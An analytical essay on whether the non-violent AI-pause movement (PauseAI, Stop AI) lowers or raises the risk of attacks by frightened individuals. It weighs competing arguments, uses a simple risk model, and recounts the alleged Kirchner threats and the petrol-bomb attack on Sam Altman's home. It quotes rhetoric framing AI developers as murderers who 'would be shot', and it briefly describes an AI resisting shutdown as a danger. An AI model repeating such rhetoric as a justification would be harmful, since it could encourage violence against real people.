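# Does a peaceful AI-pause movement make violence by frightened individuals less or more likely?

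## The AI-pause movement and what the question asks

The AI-pause movement is made up of groups that campaign, by lawful or at least non-violent means, to halt or slow the development of the most advanced AI. The best known are PauseAI, the separately run PauseAI US, and Stop AI, which all began as a handful of volunteers in 2023 and 2024. Since an attack in April 2026 on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, people have argued over whether the movement makes such violence more or less likely. Its defenders say it gives frightened people a legitimate way to act and a community that urges restraint (the outlet argument). Its critics say it spreads or deepens the fear behind the attacks, whatever its members say about non-violence (the alarm argument).

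### Why some people fear advanced AI

AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most intellectual tasks, and then systems that surpass them. People fear these systems because nobody can yet guarantee that they would pursue the goals their makers intended. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) illustrates the danger with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very powerful machine is told only to make as many paperclips as possible and eliminates humanity in the process. Systems built for quite different purposes could also come into conflict with people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. Some campaigners worry most about recursive self-improvement, where each AI system helps to build a more capable successor and humans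 lose control of the process.

Many people who hold this view work in the field. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asking companies to pause. Two months later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to warn about AI. The heads of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI then put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance above 10 percent within one decade.

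Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is and what form it would take. But who gives the warning matters a good deal to the question of violence. A person who has never heard of PauseAI can learn from a newspaper, or from the people who sell AI, that it might kill everyone.

### The groups and their rules

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and took the name from the Future of Life Institute's letter. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is now the group's largest single funder. The first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and local chapters followed in other countries. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to work on the most capable ("frontier") systems until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Its organisers also value companionship for its own sake,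 and the group's statement of values encourages members to meet in person, make friends and feel at home. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist and works from Berkeley.

Both organisations reject violence and law-breaking. Under PauseAI's code for protesters, participants promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law, and report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police. The last item in the code is "action over doom", a promise to talk about solutions. A second PauseAI code covers events and online spaces and names a contact for reporting breaches. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid any association with extreme views. Such controls work best on people who want a role, but anyone can join PauseAI's public chat server without taking one.

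Stop AI began with a quarrel over the ban on law-breaking. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, which means breaking a law openly and without violence, usually expecting arrest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men started their own group in 2024. Stop AI fits the usual description of a splinter group, a smaller group that leaves a movement over tactics and adopts more extreme ones, although its more extreme tactic, sitting in front of a gate, was nonviolent.

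An organiser set out Stop AI's plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). On 21 October 2024, members would sit down to block the entrance to OpenAI's office, let the police arrest them, and come back after each release until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The organiser stressed that the group refuses to work with any activist whose plans are not peaceful. Stop AI describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation. It demands a permanent ban on AGI, which goes further than PauseAI's demand.

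Stop AI's early message also went further. In a 2024 text, the organiser argued that the long-term risk of extinction from AGI is above 99 percent, several times Hinton's figure, and one of the group's banners read "AI Will Kill Us All". The group that most openly courted arrest thus also made some of the starkest claims about the danger, while forbidding violence as firmly as PauseAI did. This combination has made it an obvious example for critics. In autumn 2025 Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought that very frightened people "just kind of shut down", and organisers began to speak about job loss, surveillance and autonomous weapons alongside extinction. Both founders were out of the group before the end of that year. Stop AI says it removed them, but Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August amid internal disputes. Kirchner's expulsion followed an alleged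 assault on Hall.

### Protest by the end of 2026

The movement has been tiny for most of its short history. PauseAI's first protest in Britain, in 2023, had two participants. One of them, Joseph Miller, now runs PauseAI UK. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Elmore, who once explained the low turnout by saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Some activists turned to methods that need few people. In September 2025 Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, taking only vitamins and electrolytes, and Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London.

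The AI-pause movement grew in 2026. In July, hundreds of people marched in San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). The movement grew fastest in September, after news spread of AI agents hacking into companies and the researcher Jacob Coxon told the public that people in the field sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. Within days, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). On 21 November, PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to what it described as its largest rally so far (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

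Turnout was still uneven. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters outside a technology conference in the same week as the September surge. Sign-ups outnumber the largest crowd by at least ten to one, which suggests that most supporters experience the movement only online. Any restraint that comes from friends and regular meetings reaches far fewer people than the movement's message does.

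Much of the protest against AI companies now comes from people outside the pause groups who have other complaints. On 10 August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's Washington office. After two hours police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, says the protest was organised by the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, an anti-AI group. A student organiser spoke of jobs, drinking water and the power of technology companies over elections. On 20 October about two dozen people rallied at OpenAI's San Francisco office as part of a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) traces that walkout to Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had launched in August. Irreplaceable's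 demand for a freeze on AI development overlaps with PauseAI's, and an organiser from the group Stop the AI Race spoke at the rally. Because the movement has no clear boundary here, claims about its effects need to specify which groups they cover.

Tactics also became more drastic towards the end of the year. Police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day the company first sold shares to the public (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Later that month Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike at the same address, and 2 December was his tenth day without food (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). He said he would end the strike if any one of eight conditions was met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes several of them, including a treaty to halt AI development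 and a label headed "AI might kill everyone" on every Anthropic product. Anthropic had given investors a similar warning in its share prospectus.

### What counts as violence

In this debate, peaceful action has to include some illegal action. A march with a permit, a hunger strike, a sit-in that blocks a door, and the occupation of a lobby are all peaceful if nobody uses force. PauseAI forbids the illegal ones, while Stop AI permits them.

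Violence here means force against people or serious force against property, such as setting fire to a building. Including property is open to dispute. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by a campaigner against AI risk, defends it on the grounds that attacks on property can escalate, that a fire can easily hurt someone, and that the public will regard arson as violence whatever activists call it. According to the essay, Stop AI also uses this broad definition. Graffiti doesn't count because it involves no real force. Threats are a separate category because, although they may frighten people and close offices, they are much weaker evidence than attacks of what someone would have done.

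Political violence is organised when a group plans or directs it, and isolated when a lone attacker plans and carries it out without direction from a group. A lone attacker may still have joined a group's chat server, read its posts or gone to its meetings. Such contact alone doesn't show whether the group pushed the person towards violence, held them back for a while, or made no difference.

The distinction matters because a movement could affect the two kinds of violence differently. It might calm isolated people by giving them company, but over some years it might also produce a small faction that loses patience with marches and turns to violence. Counting only lone attackers would miss the violence by that faction.

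### Three comparisons

Anyone who says that a movement makes violence "more likely" is comparing the world with what would have happened otherwise. People in this dispute often talk past each other because they tend to have different alternatives in mind.

PauseAI's defenders assume that people would be just as afraid without the movement. PauseAI wrote in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that "the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is not silence" but desperate individuals acting alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same assumption when she told Goldman that organisers should "give people something other than violence to do". The assumption is right if the fear comes mainly from scientists, company heads and the news. The September surge gives it some support, because the mass of new members joined after a public warning and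 a run of alarming stories. But the surge covers one country and a few weeks, and PauseAI had by then been repeating the warning for three years.

Critics think people would be less afraid without the movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". On this view, the movement offers an outlet for fear that it partly creates. It is hard to establish how much of the fear it creates, because more famous people make the same claims as its members.

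A third comparison is between the movement as it is and the same movement run differently, with another message, other tactics or stricter control of its forums. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, was making this comparison when, after Kirchner disappeared, he urged fellow activists to stop claiming that AGI may kill everyone by 2027. Someone can think the movement should exist and still find some of its slogans dangerous. Organisers cannot decide how frightened the public will be, but they can change a slogan or close a forum, so this comparison is the most useful to them.

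An example with invented figures shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose the expected number of attacks in a year is the number of very frightened people multiplied by each one's chance of attacking. Suppose also that the movement raises the number of frightened people from 100,000 to 130,000 and cuts each person's chance of attacking by a fifth.

| Situation | Very frightened people | Chance that each attacks in a year | Expected attacks |
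|---|---|---|---|
| The movement as it is | 130,000 | 1 in 62,500 | 2.08 |
| No movement, same fear | 130,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2.60 |
| No movement, less fear | 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2.00 |
| A movement with a calmer message | 110,000 | 1 in 62,500 | 1.76 |

With these numbers, the movement prevents a fifth of the attacks if the fear would have existed anyway, but increases attacks by 4 percent if the movement is the source of the extra fear. In either case, a calmer movement would lead to fewer attacks than the existing one. A defender, a critic and a reformer could all be right at once, and evidence that settles one comparison may be nearly useless for another. For instance, an experiment on whether frightening messages make people more willing to use force is relevant to the second and third comparisons but barely relevant to the first.

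The table also makes a simplification that favours neither side. It gives every frightened person the same chance of attacking, when almost all of them have a chance close to zero and a very few have a higher one. The answer depends on how the movement affects those few. The friendships and rules inside PauseAI might matter a great deal if they come to meetings, but if they mostly read alone, they would absorb the movement's warning without forming those friendships or learning those rules.

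## The two arguments, step by step

### The outlet argument

PauseAI put the outlet argument most fully in its statement on the April attack. As a chain of steps, it goes like this:

1. People who are truly afraid for their future look for ways to act.
2. A peaceful movement offers them some, such as protests, petitions, lobbying and public education.
3. Those who take part gain company, and people who urge restraint.
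4. Without the movement the same people would be just as afraid, and alone.

Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI talks of giving people something to do other than violence, which assumes that lawful action replaces violence. But lawful action may only come first, since someone can march for a year, see nothing change and decide that marching is useless. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the 20-year-old whom prosecutors accuse of the April attack, had earlier told a podcast that "we need to exhaust all our peaceful means" before considering violence, according to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026). A person who thinks this way will stay peaceful only while he believes peaceful means might work.

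The outlet therefore depends on efficacy, the belief that a given kind of action can achieve its aim, and a movement cannot create all of that belief itself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column written days after the attack, argues that people who believe votes and laws can rein in AI companies are much less likely to turn violent. It then lists OpenAI's efforts to prevent or weaken such laws, including its lobbying against a California safety bill and the European Union's AI Act. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, gave Goldman an older example. The Luddites, early nineteenth-century English textile workers, objected to the way employers brought in machines, and turned to violence after nobody listened. If Lubrano and the columnist are right, legislators and companies partly control how well PauseAI's outlet works. PauseAI admits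 that some frightened people have lost faith in the democratic process, and tells them that a pause is "entirely achievable".

Jordyn Abrams, an extremism researcher at George Washington University, offers some outside support in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026). Abrams points out that many people in Indianapolis spoke against a data centre that their councillor supported, and only one turned to violence. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hardly anyone shoots at a councillor's house, whether or not there is a lawful campaign to join. A useful test would compare Indianapolis with an equally angry town that had no campaign, but Abrams doesn't make that comparison.

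Moreno-Gama seems to have had little of the contact with other activists that the argument relies on. He posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public server in about two years and never came to an event. PauseAI's moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. When he asked on Stop AI's forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, the answer was a firm yes, and he stopped posting. Both groups enforced their rules, but when someone goes quiet after an answer like that, other members lose the chance to change his mind.

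### The alarm argument

The critics start from what the movement tells people. Nirit Weiss-Blatt and the technology investor Garry Tan have made the best-known versions, which share these steps:

1. Campaigners tell the public that AI will probably kill everyone, and soon.
2. A few listeners take this literally and are overwhelmed by it.
3. Compared with the death of everyone, almost any act that might prevent it seems justified.
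4. A ban on violence doesn't undo this reasoning, because a listener can believe the warning and ignore the rule.

Tan (2026), in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, explains the third step with the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. Tan writes that the movement gave a young man a version of this puzzle with all of humanity on the main track. It probably matters that Moreno-Gama had described himself in a college essay as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results.

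A belief in imminent extinction can also weaken the fear of punishment. Weiss-Blatt collected examples in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, written after Kirchner disappeared in November 2025. In a 2024 interview, Kirchner explained why he was willing to be arrested at a sit-in, saying that he didn't care about his criminal record because people might all be dead soon. The same thought would make a long prison sentence less of a deterrent to someone planning violence. Stop AI also described its blockades as an attempt to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". Most people accept that force against a murderer can be self-defence, so a reader who takes the phrase literally has an excuse for violence.

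In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) finds a similar pattern in religious and far-right extremism, arguing that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The jihadist group Islamic State used the expectation of an apocalypse to excuse brutality and hurry its followers along. The analogy is limited, since Islamic State ordered its followers to kill, while PauseAI reports people who threaten to do so.

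Tan makes a stronger claim than Weiss-Blatt, and he overstates it when he calls the recent attacks the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. Many researchers and tens of thousands of PauseAI's supporters hold the same belief about extinction. If that belief normally led to violence, there would be far more attacks. Weiss-Blatt's claim is about young, anxious followers looking for a purpose, so she would expect a handful of attackers among a great many believers. But almost any small number of attacks would fit her claim. She deserves some credit for raising the concern early. In December 2024, almost a year before Kirchner's alleged threats closed OpenAI's offices, she publicly asked whether Stop AI was creating the next Unabomber, a reference to Theodore Kaczynski, who spent 17 years bombing people he associated with modern technology.

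Tan is also imprecise about who belongs to the movement. He says Moreno-Gama held six "community roles" in PauseAI, while PauseAI says he had no role at all. Both could be accurate, because on Discord, the chat service PauseAI uses, a role can be just a label on an account. Tan also holds newspapers, politicians, wealthy donors and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responsible. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of extinction for longer than almost anyone, but he isn't a member of PauseAI. Because Tan's argument applies to everyone who discusses extinction in public, it does little to show whether PauseAI in particular should hold marches.

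Some rhetoric from inside the movement did worse than alarm people. Weiss-Blatt quotes a September 2024 post in which Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other founder, wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution in proportion to the danger, many of the developers would be shot. A follower could easily miss the difference between that remark and the group's promise of non-violence. The post is good evidence for stricter control of what leaders write, but much weaker evidence against warning people at all.

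### Does the belief imply violence?

People often state the alarm argument as an inference that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone would be attacking AI companies, or at least approving of such attacks. The writer Sarah Haider has argued something like this in good faith. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme and puts the risk of catastrophe at about 50 percent, raised it with John Alioto, an AI engineer who dislikes what he calls the violent rhetoric of Shapira's side. *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (Shapira, 2026) records that Alioto first called the inference valid, but categorically rejected it when Shapira made clear that he meant attacks like the one on Altman's home.

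Shapira and Alioto had spent most of an hour discussing the use of force by states. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on the largest AI projects and wrote in *Time* magazine that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Shapira regards this proposal as an ordinary treaty with a means of enforcement. Alioto thinks vivid language causes needless alarm, so he would have accepted "sufficient deterrent", even knowing that it might include military action. They disagree about wording, which could matter to a frightened reader even when the policy is the same.

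But even if it is a mistake to infer from likely extinction that violence is justified, a few people may do so, and that is enough for the alarm argument to work. Critics should therefore be careful with the taunt that true believers would already be violent, since it repeats the inference to people who might act on it. Yudkowsky accuses some accelerationists, people who want AI development to go faster, of using the taunt to provoke violence that would discredit their opponents.

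### Who spreads the fear

Defenders of the movement reply that much of the fear comes from the companies. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The year before, Elon Musk had spoken of "summoning the demon". When Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after the attack, Platformer responded by quoting both statements. The warnings have continued. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The Washington Times (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writing that "no one is prepared" for what would happen if machine intelligence continued to rise rapidly.

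Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, nonetheless blamed the April attack on incendiary talk by "doomers", a dismissive name for people who think AI will probably end in catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. A Gizmodo writer replied to Lehane that executives had raised the alarm first, partly as a sales tactic. A company facing regulation benefits if its critics look dangerous, and PauseAI benefits if people believe it makes violence less likely.

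Some of the fear may come from the way researchers talk about probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. The public hears it the way passengers would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. So a researcher who is only trying to be candid can frighten people.

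Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, blames the industry's optimism as much as its warnings. He told an event reported by The National that "AI evangelism" leaves vulnerable people desperate. Executives say that AI will change everything and that nobody can stop it, and listeners who expect to lose their jobs conclude that they have no recourse. If he is right, an optimistic sales pitch that never mentions extinction could still push someone towards violence, and a quieter pause movement would not prevent that. He and Lubrano warned against confusing calls for regulation with extremism. Veilleux-Lepage defended New York's temporary halt on new data centres as a way to make companies more accountable.

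The warning that spread furthest in 2026 came from Coxon, an employee who had just left Anthropic. Fortune (2026) compares the response with the one Hinton received in 2023. When Hinton gave his warning, the public was mostly astonished by ChatGPT and did not yet object to data centres. By the time Coxon spoke, there was a backlash that helped spread the warning. Senators took it up, and more than 100 million accounts on X saw it. Public anger over electricity bills and jobs had probably done more than PauseAI's protests to make people receptive.

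How much this reply helps the movement depends on where dangerous individuals get their fear, and the evidence from the one well-documented case is mixed. Moreno-Gama reportedly borrowed Amodei's phrase for future AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and cited his 25 percent estimate. But in an interview recorded in January 2026, which Longview Investigations published after the attack, he said that what "really got me into it" was the arguments of Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy. All three campaign against building superintelligence, and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder. Moreno-Gama had come across AI-safety advocates through online videos. If his account is right, closing PauseAI would have left his fear much as it was, but it might have been different if nobody had campaigned about extinction.

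Other people also frighten the public, but that doesn't clear the movement of responsibility either, because a second source of fear can add to the first. Campaigners repeat the message more often than executives do, and they also tell listeners to do something about it. That call to act could make the fear more dangerous or more manageable. Abrams's position seems the most reasonable. She holds that apocalyptic language carries a risk whoever uses it, and that industry leaders have used a great deal of it. She still wants companies to be open about the dangers, but it isn't obvious how a company could honestly report a one-in-four chance of catastrophe without frightening anyone.

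### When the warning may be true

If the movement frightened someone who would otherwise have been calm, and that person attacked somebody, the attack wouldn't show that the movement's warning that AI could kill everyone is false. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, mocks the idea that the laws of physics rule out any danger that somebody might use to justify violence. He is right that this is a mistake, which logicians call the appeal to consequences.

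He also argues that the possible reaction of a "madman" should not decide what the public may discuss. He thinks leaders have a duty to ask their followers, clearly and repeatedly, not to be violent, but that no civic movement can promise that every unstable person will listen. Silence would also do harm, because people cannot vote to prevent a danger that nobody is allowed to describe.

This is a strong defence of the right to warn, but it doesn't refute the alarm argument's claim that warnings cause some attacks. A person can accept both, just as a doctor can think a vaccine worthwhile while admitting that it has side effects. The defence also covers only what the speaker has good reason to believe. It does little to justify a date chosen without evidence, or Stop AI's figure of 99 percent if the evidence supports 20. Campaigners who rely on the truth of their warning have to be careful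 about its accuracy.

### The movement's case against violence

Leading campaigners say both that violence is wrong and that it would fail. Tan thinks they mean only the second. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply to a journalist who asked why he wasn't attacking data centres. Yudkowsky asked whether the journalist would conclude that everyone was safe after seeing a headline saying that he had. Tan calls this restraint "strategic, not moral".

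The charge doesn't fit PauseAI, which calls the attacks on Altman "morally wrong" and writes that it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help. It is only partly fair to Yudkowsky. He distinguishes the force of law, which people can foresee and avoid by obeying known rules, from private violence, which they can't, and he writes that Altman should have nothing to fear beyond the law. But he chooses to base his case on the argument that violence wouldn't work, because he thinks anyone can follow it, even readers who don't believe his side has morals.

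On that argument, preventing the catastrophe requires a ban on superintelligence that holds everywhere, because a system built in one country could kill people in every other. Stopping one executive, researcher or company wouldn't achieve that, since others would take their place and buy the same chips. Halting 5 percent of AI research would, in Yudkowsky's view, only make everyone die slightly later, whereas closing one coal-fired power station does leave a little less carbon dioxide in the air. Only governments acting together could enforce the ban, and violence would lose campaigners the public sympathy they need to persuade governments. Yudkowsky compares an attacker to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is.

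*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on the same forum, LessWrong, gives 18 reasons why attacks would make matters worse. For instance, frightened company leaders might hurry, and companies could cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits. China's government would probably stop talking to any movement linked to violence, which would end the best hope of a treaty. The post also addresses readers who think the situation is too hopeless to get worse, arguing that a rise in the chance of extinction from 98 to 99 percent would still be a terrible loss.

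These arguments seem unlikely to persuade a desperate reader. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post agreed with him but thought the puppies were a poor comparison, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence over AI. A person tempted by violence might think, however crudely, that removing him would delay the danger. Another commenter suggested that such a person might hope to frighten others in the industry or to prove how serious the danger was. A related complaint about the 18 reasons was that people who favour violence won't come forward to argue, so the post's author would never learn which reasons had failed to persuade them.

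Moreno-Gama's interview is the nearest thing to a test. Asked in January whether someone should kill Altman, he paused and replied that "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent". He had already accepted, at least in words, the main point of the case from failure. The attack that prosecutors accuse him of took place less than three months later. According to Longview Investigations, police say he was carrying a document that expressed the hope that others would follow his example. If that is true, the argument that Altman was replaceable did not address his plan, because he hoped to have an effect through imitators. But he may have hidden his views from the journalist, and his lawyer says he was in a mental health crisis, in which case a better essay might have made no difference.

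The case from failure also has a weakness, which is that it works only while the reader believes violence will fail. The moral case doesn't depend on that belief, though a reader who expects billions of deaths may feel that preventing them outweighs it. So the two probably work better together than either alone. A personal appeal may work better still. After Kirchner disappeared, Stop AI wrote to him publicly that, as far as it knew, he hadn't yet "crossed a line you can't come back from". The message came from people he knew and offered him a way back, which no general essay can do.

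### A simple model

A movement can calm its members and frighten strangers in the same week, and the overall effect then depends on how many there are of each. A short formula keeps track of this:

**R = g × [(1 − m) × s + m × r]**

R is the expected number of attacks with the movement divided by the expected number without it, so a value above 1 means that the movement increases violence. The other letters stand for these quantities:

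- g is the growth in the number of very frightened people. If the movement makes their number a fifth larger, g is 1.2.
- m is the share of those people whom the movement reaches, in the sense that it gives them company, rules and something to do.
- r is the movement's effect on the risk that a person it reaches will attack. If it halves the risk, r is 0.5.
- s is its effect on the risk among the rest, who may see its posts and banners but never join in. A value of 1 means no effect.

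Suppose that without the movement there would be N frightened people, with an average chance p of attacking. The expected number of attacks is then N × p. With the movement there are g × N frightened people. A share m of them have an average chance r × p of attacking, and the rest have an average chance s × p. Adding the expected attacks from the two groups and dividing by N × p gives the formula for R. N and p, which nobody knows, cancel out. The earlier table of invented figures used the special case in which the movement reaches everyone (m = 1). With g = 1.3 and r = 0.8, R is 1.04.

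Now suppose the movement increases the number of frightened people by a fifth and halves the risk of violence among those it reaches. These figures are also invented.

| Share reached (m) | Effect on the rest (s) | Calculation | R | Compared with no movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 × (0.9 + 0.05) | 1.14 | 14 percent more attacks |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 × (0.6 + 0.2) | 0.96 | 4 percent fewer attacks |
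| 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 × (0.66 + 0.2) | 1.03 | 3 percent more attacks |

The movement lowers its own members' risk of violence equally in all three cases. If it reaches one in ten frightened people, violence still increases, because its message frightens more people than the movement takes in. If it reaches four in ten, violence falls. But violence rises again if the message also makes the frightened people outside the movement a tenth more dangerous. If the message has no effect on those outside, the movement has to reach more than a third of frightened people to reduce violence overall. If it raises their risk by a tenth, the threshold is about 44 percent.

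PauseAI argues, in effect, that g is close to 1, because scientists and companies would have frightened people anyway, and that r is well below 1. If g is exactly 1 and s is at most 1, any reach reduces violence. Platformer's list of warnings by executives is also evidence about g. Weiss-Blatt thinks g is well above 1, and her description of anxious followers absorbing talk of doom suggests she thinks the same of s. Tan would probably put even r above 1, since he believes PauseAI's community helped to form an attacker. The essays against violence are attempts to lower s, because people can read them without joining. Yudkowsky's point about the truth of the warning is not about any of these quantities, so he could accept that R was 1.14 and still say that people must be free to speak.

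The answer depends on m, but neither side says much about it. It should measure the share of attacks that would have come from people the movement reaches, which may be much smaller than the share of frightened people it reaches. Suppose the movement reaches 40 percent of frightened people, but they are the steadier ones, who would have committed only 10 percent of the attacks. Then m should be 0.1, and a movement that seemed to reduce violence by 4 percent increases it by 14 percent. A similar correction to g can lower the estimate of violence. If the people the movement newly frightens are only half as likely to attack as those who were already frightened, g should be 1.1, and the increase shrinks to under 5 percent.

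The formula also treats r as fixed, but it could change as the movement succeeds or fails. Membership might halve a person's risk of committing violence in a hopeful first year and raise it after several years of failure, particularly for someone who joined to try every peaceful option first.

In the formula, r compares the same people with and without the movement, so comparing members with non-members could easily give the wrong value. Suppose a survey found that PauseAI's members were half as likely as other frightened people to favour violence. That could mean that membership calms people, that calm people join, or that the group expels the others. In either of the last two cases, r might be exactly 1.

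Critics may be making the same mistake in the other direction when they treat Moreno-Gama's presence on PauseAI's server as evidence that the server did harm. People who are terrified of AI tend to look for places to talk about it. If 30 percent of them joined the server and it had no effect on anyone, about 30 percent of attackers would still have been on it.

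## Violence and threats linked to AI in 2025 and 2026

The dispute about the movement mostly concerns Sam Kirchner, who co-founded Stop AI, and Daniel Moreno-Gama, who occasionally posted on PauseAI's public server. Most of what the public knows about their alleged crimes comes from police, prosecutors and fellow activists.

### Sam Kirchner

Kirchner, who was 27 in November 2025, had taken part in PauseAI before leaving to help found Stop AI. He was arrested in February 2025 for blocking the doors of an OpenAI office. According to Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, he became angry that the group's efforts were too slow and too limited.

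That November he allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, Stop AI's elected leader, during an internal dispute. According to Goldman, he had reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. A fellow member remembered him saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me".

Stop AI described its response in a statement that Techdirt reproduced. Members met Kirchner later on the day of the alleged assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. The group blocked his access to its money, expelled him, and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. Nothing came of that report. Members kept in touch with him until Thursday evening, 20 November, and did not think he was an immediate threat or had a weapon. But he had failed to appear at a court hearing about his February arrest, and on Friday morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked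 and empty. They contacted the police again and took steps to warn security staff at the big AI companies.

On the same day, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI said in its statement that it knew of no specific threat. Both accounts could be true, because the callers may have heard something that Stop AI didn't know about when it issued the statement. The most serious allegation against Kirchner rests on what unnamed people told the police, and he hasn't been present to respond.

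Two weeks later, his friends feared for his safety, while the police feared he would target OpenAI's staff. He was still missing when Goldman wrote about the case on 15 April 2026. In July, Raphael Kahan (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet, still called the disappearance a mystery. None of these accounts connects him with an attack on anyone at an AI company.

This case fits poorly with a simple version of the outlet argument. Kirchner had what a peaceful movement can offer: friends, rules, regular protests, and a leading role in planning them. If his colleagues are right, he still gave up on non-violence because the campaign seemed too slow, as would be expected if his restraint depended on believing that peaceful protest would work.

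But belonging to a group also meant that other people noticed. A man who reached the same conclusion alone might have told nobody, and OpenAI would have had no warning. A group that fails to calm a member or change his mind can still make an attack less likely by reporting him, a benefit neither side says much about. In the model above, this would lower r, the risk among the people the movement reaches, by an amount that depends partly on how the police respond. They seem to have done little with Stop AI's first call.

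Expelling Kirchner weakened his ties to the people best placed to change his mind, but keeping him would have been unfair to Hall and possibly unsafe. For a few days the group tried a compromise in which he was out of the organisation but members still spoke to him. This may have been the best choice available, although by the end of it his flat was empty.

### Daniel Moreno-Gama

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire on a metal gate and hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, police arrested Moreno-Gama outside OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. He had allegedly told security guards there that he meant to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he had travelled from his home in a Houston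 suburb. He was 20, worked in a pizzeria and attended a community college.

Altman at first linked the attack to a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker*, but a document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama suggests a different motive. In it he allegedly wrote about "our impending extinction", threatened Altman, and said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". Prosecutors say it also listed the names and addresses of AI executives.

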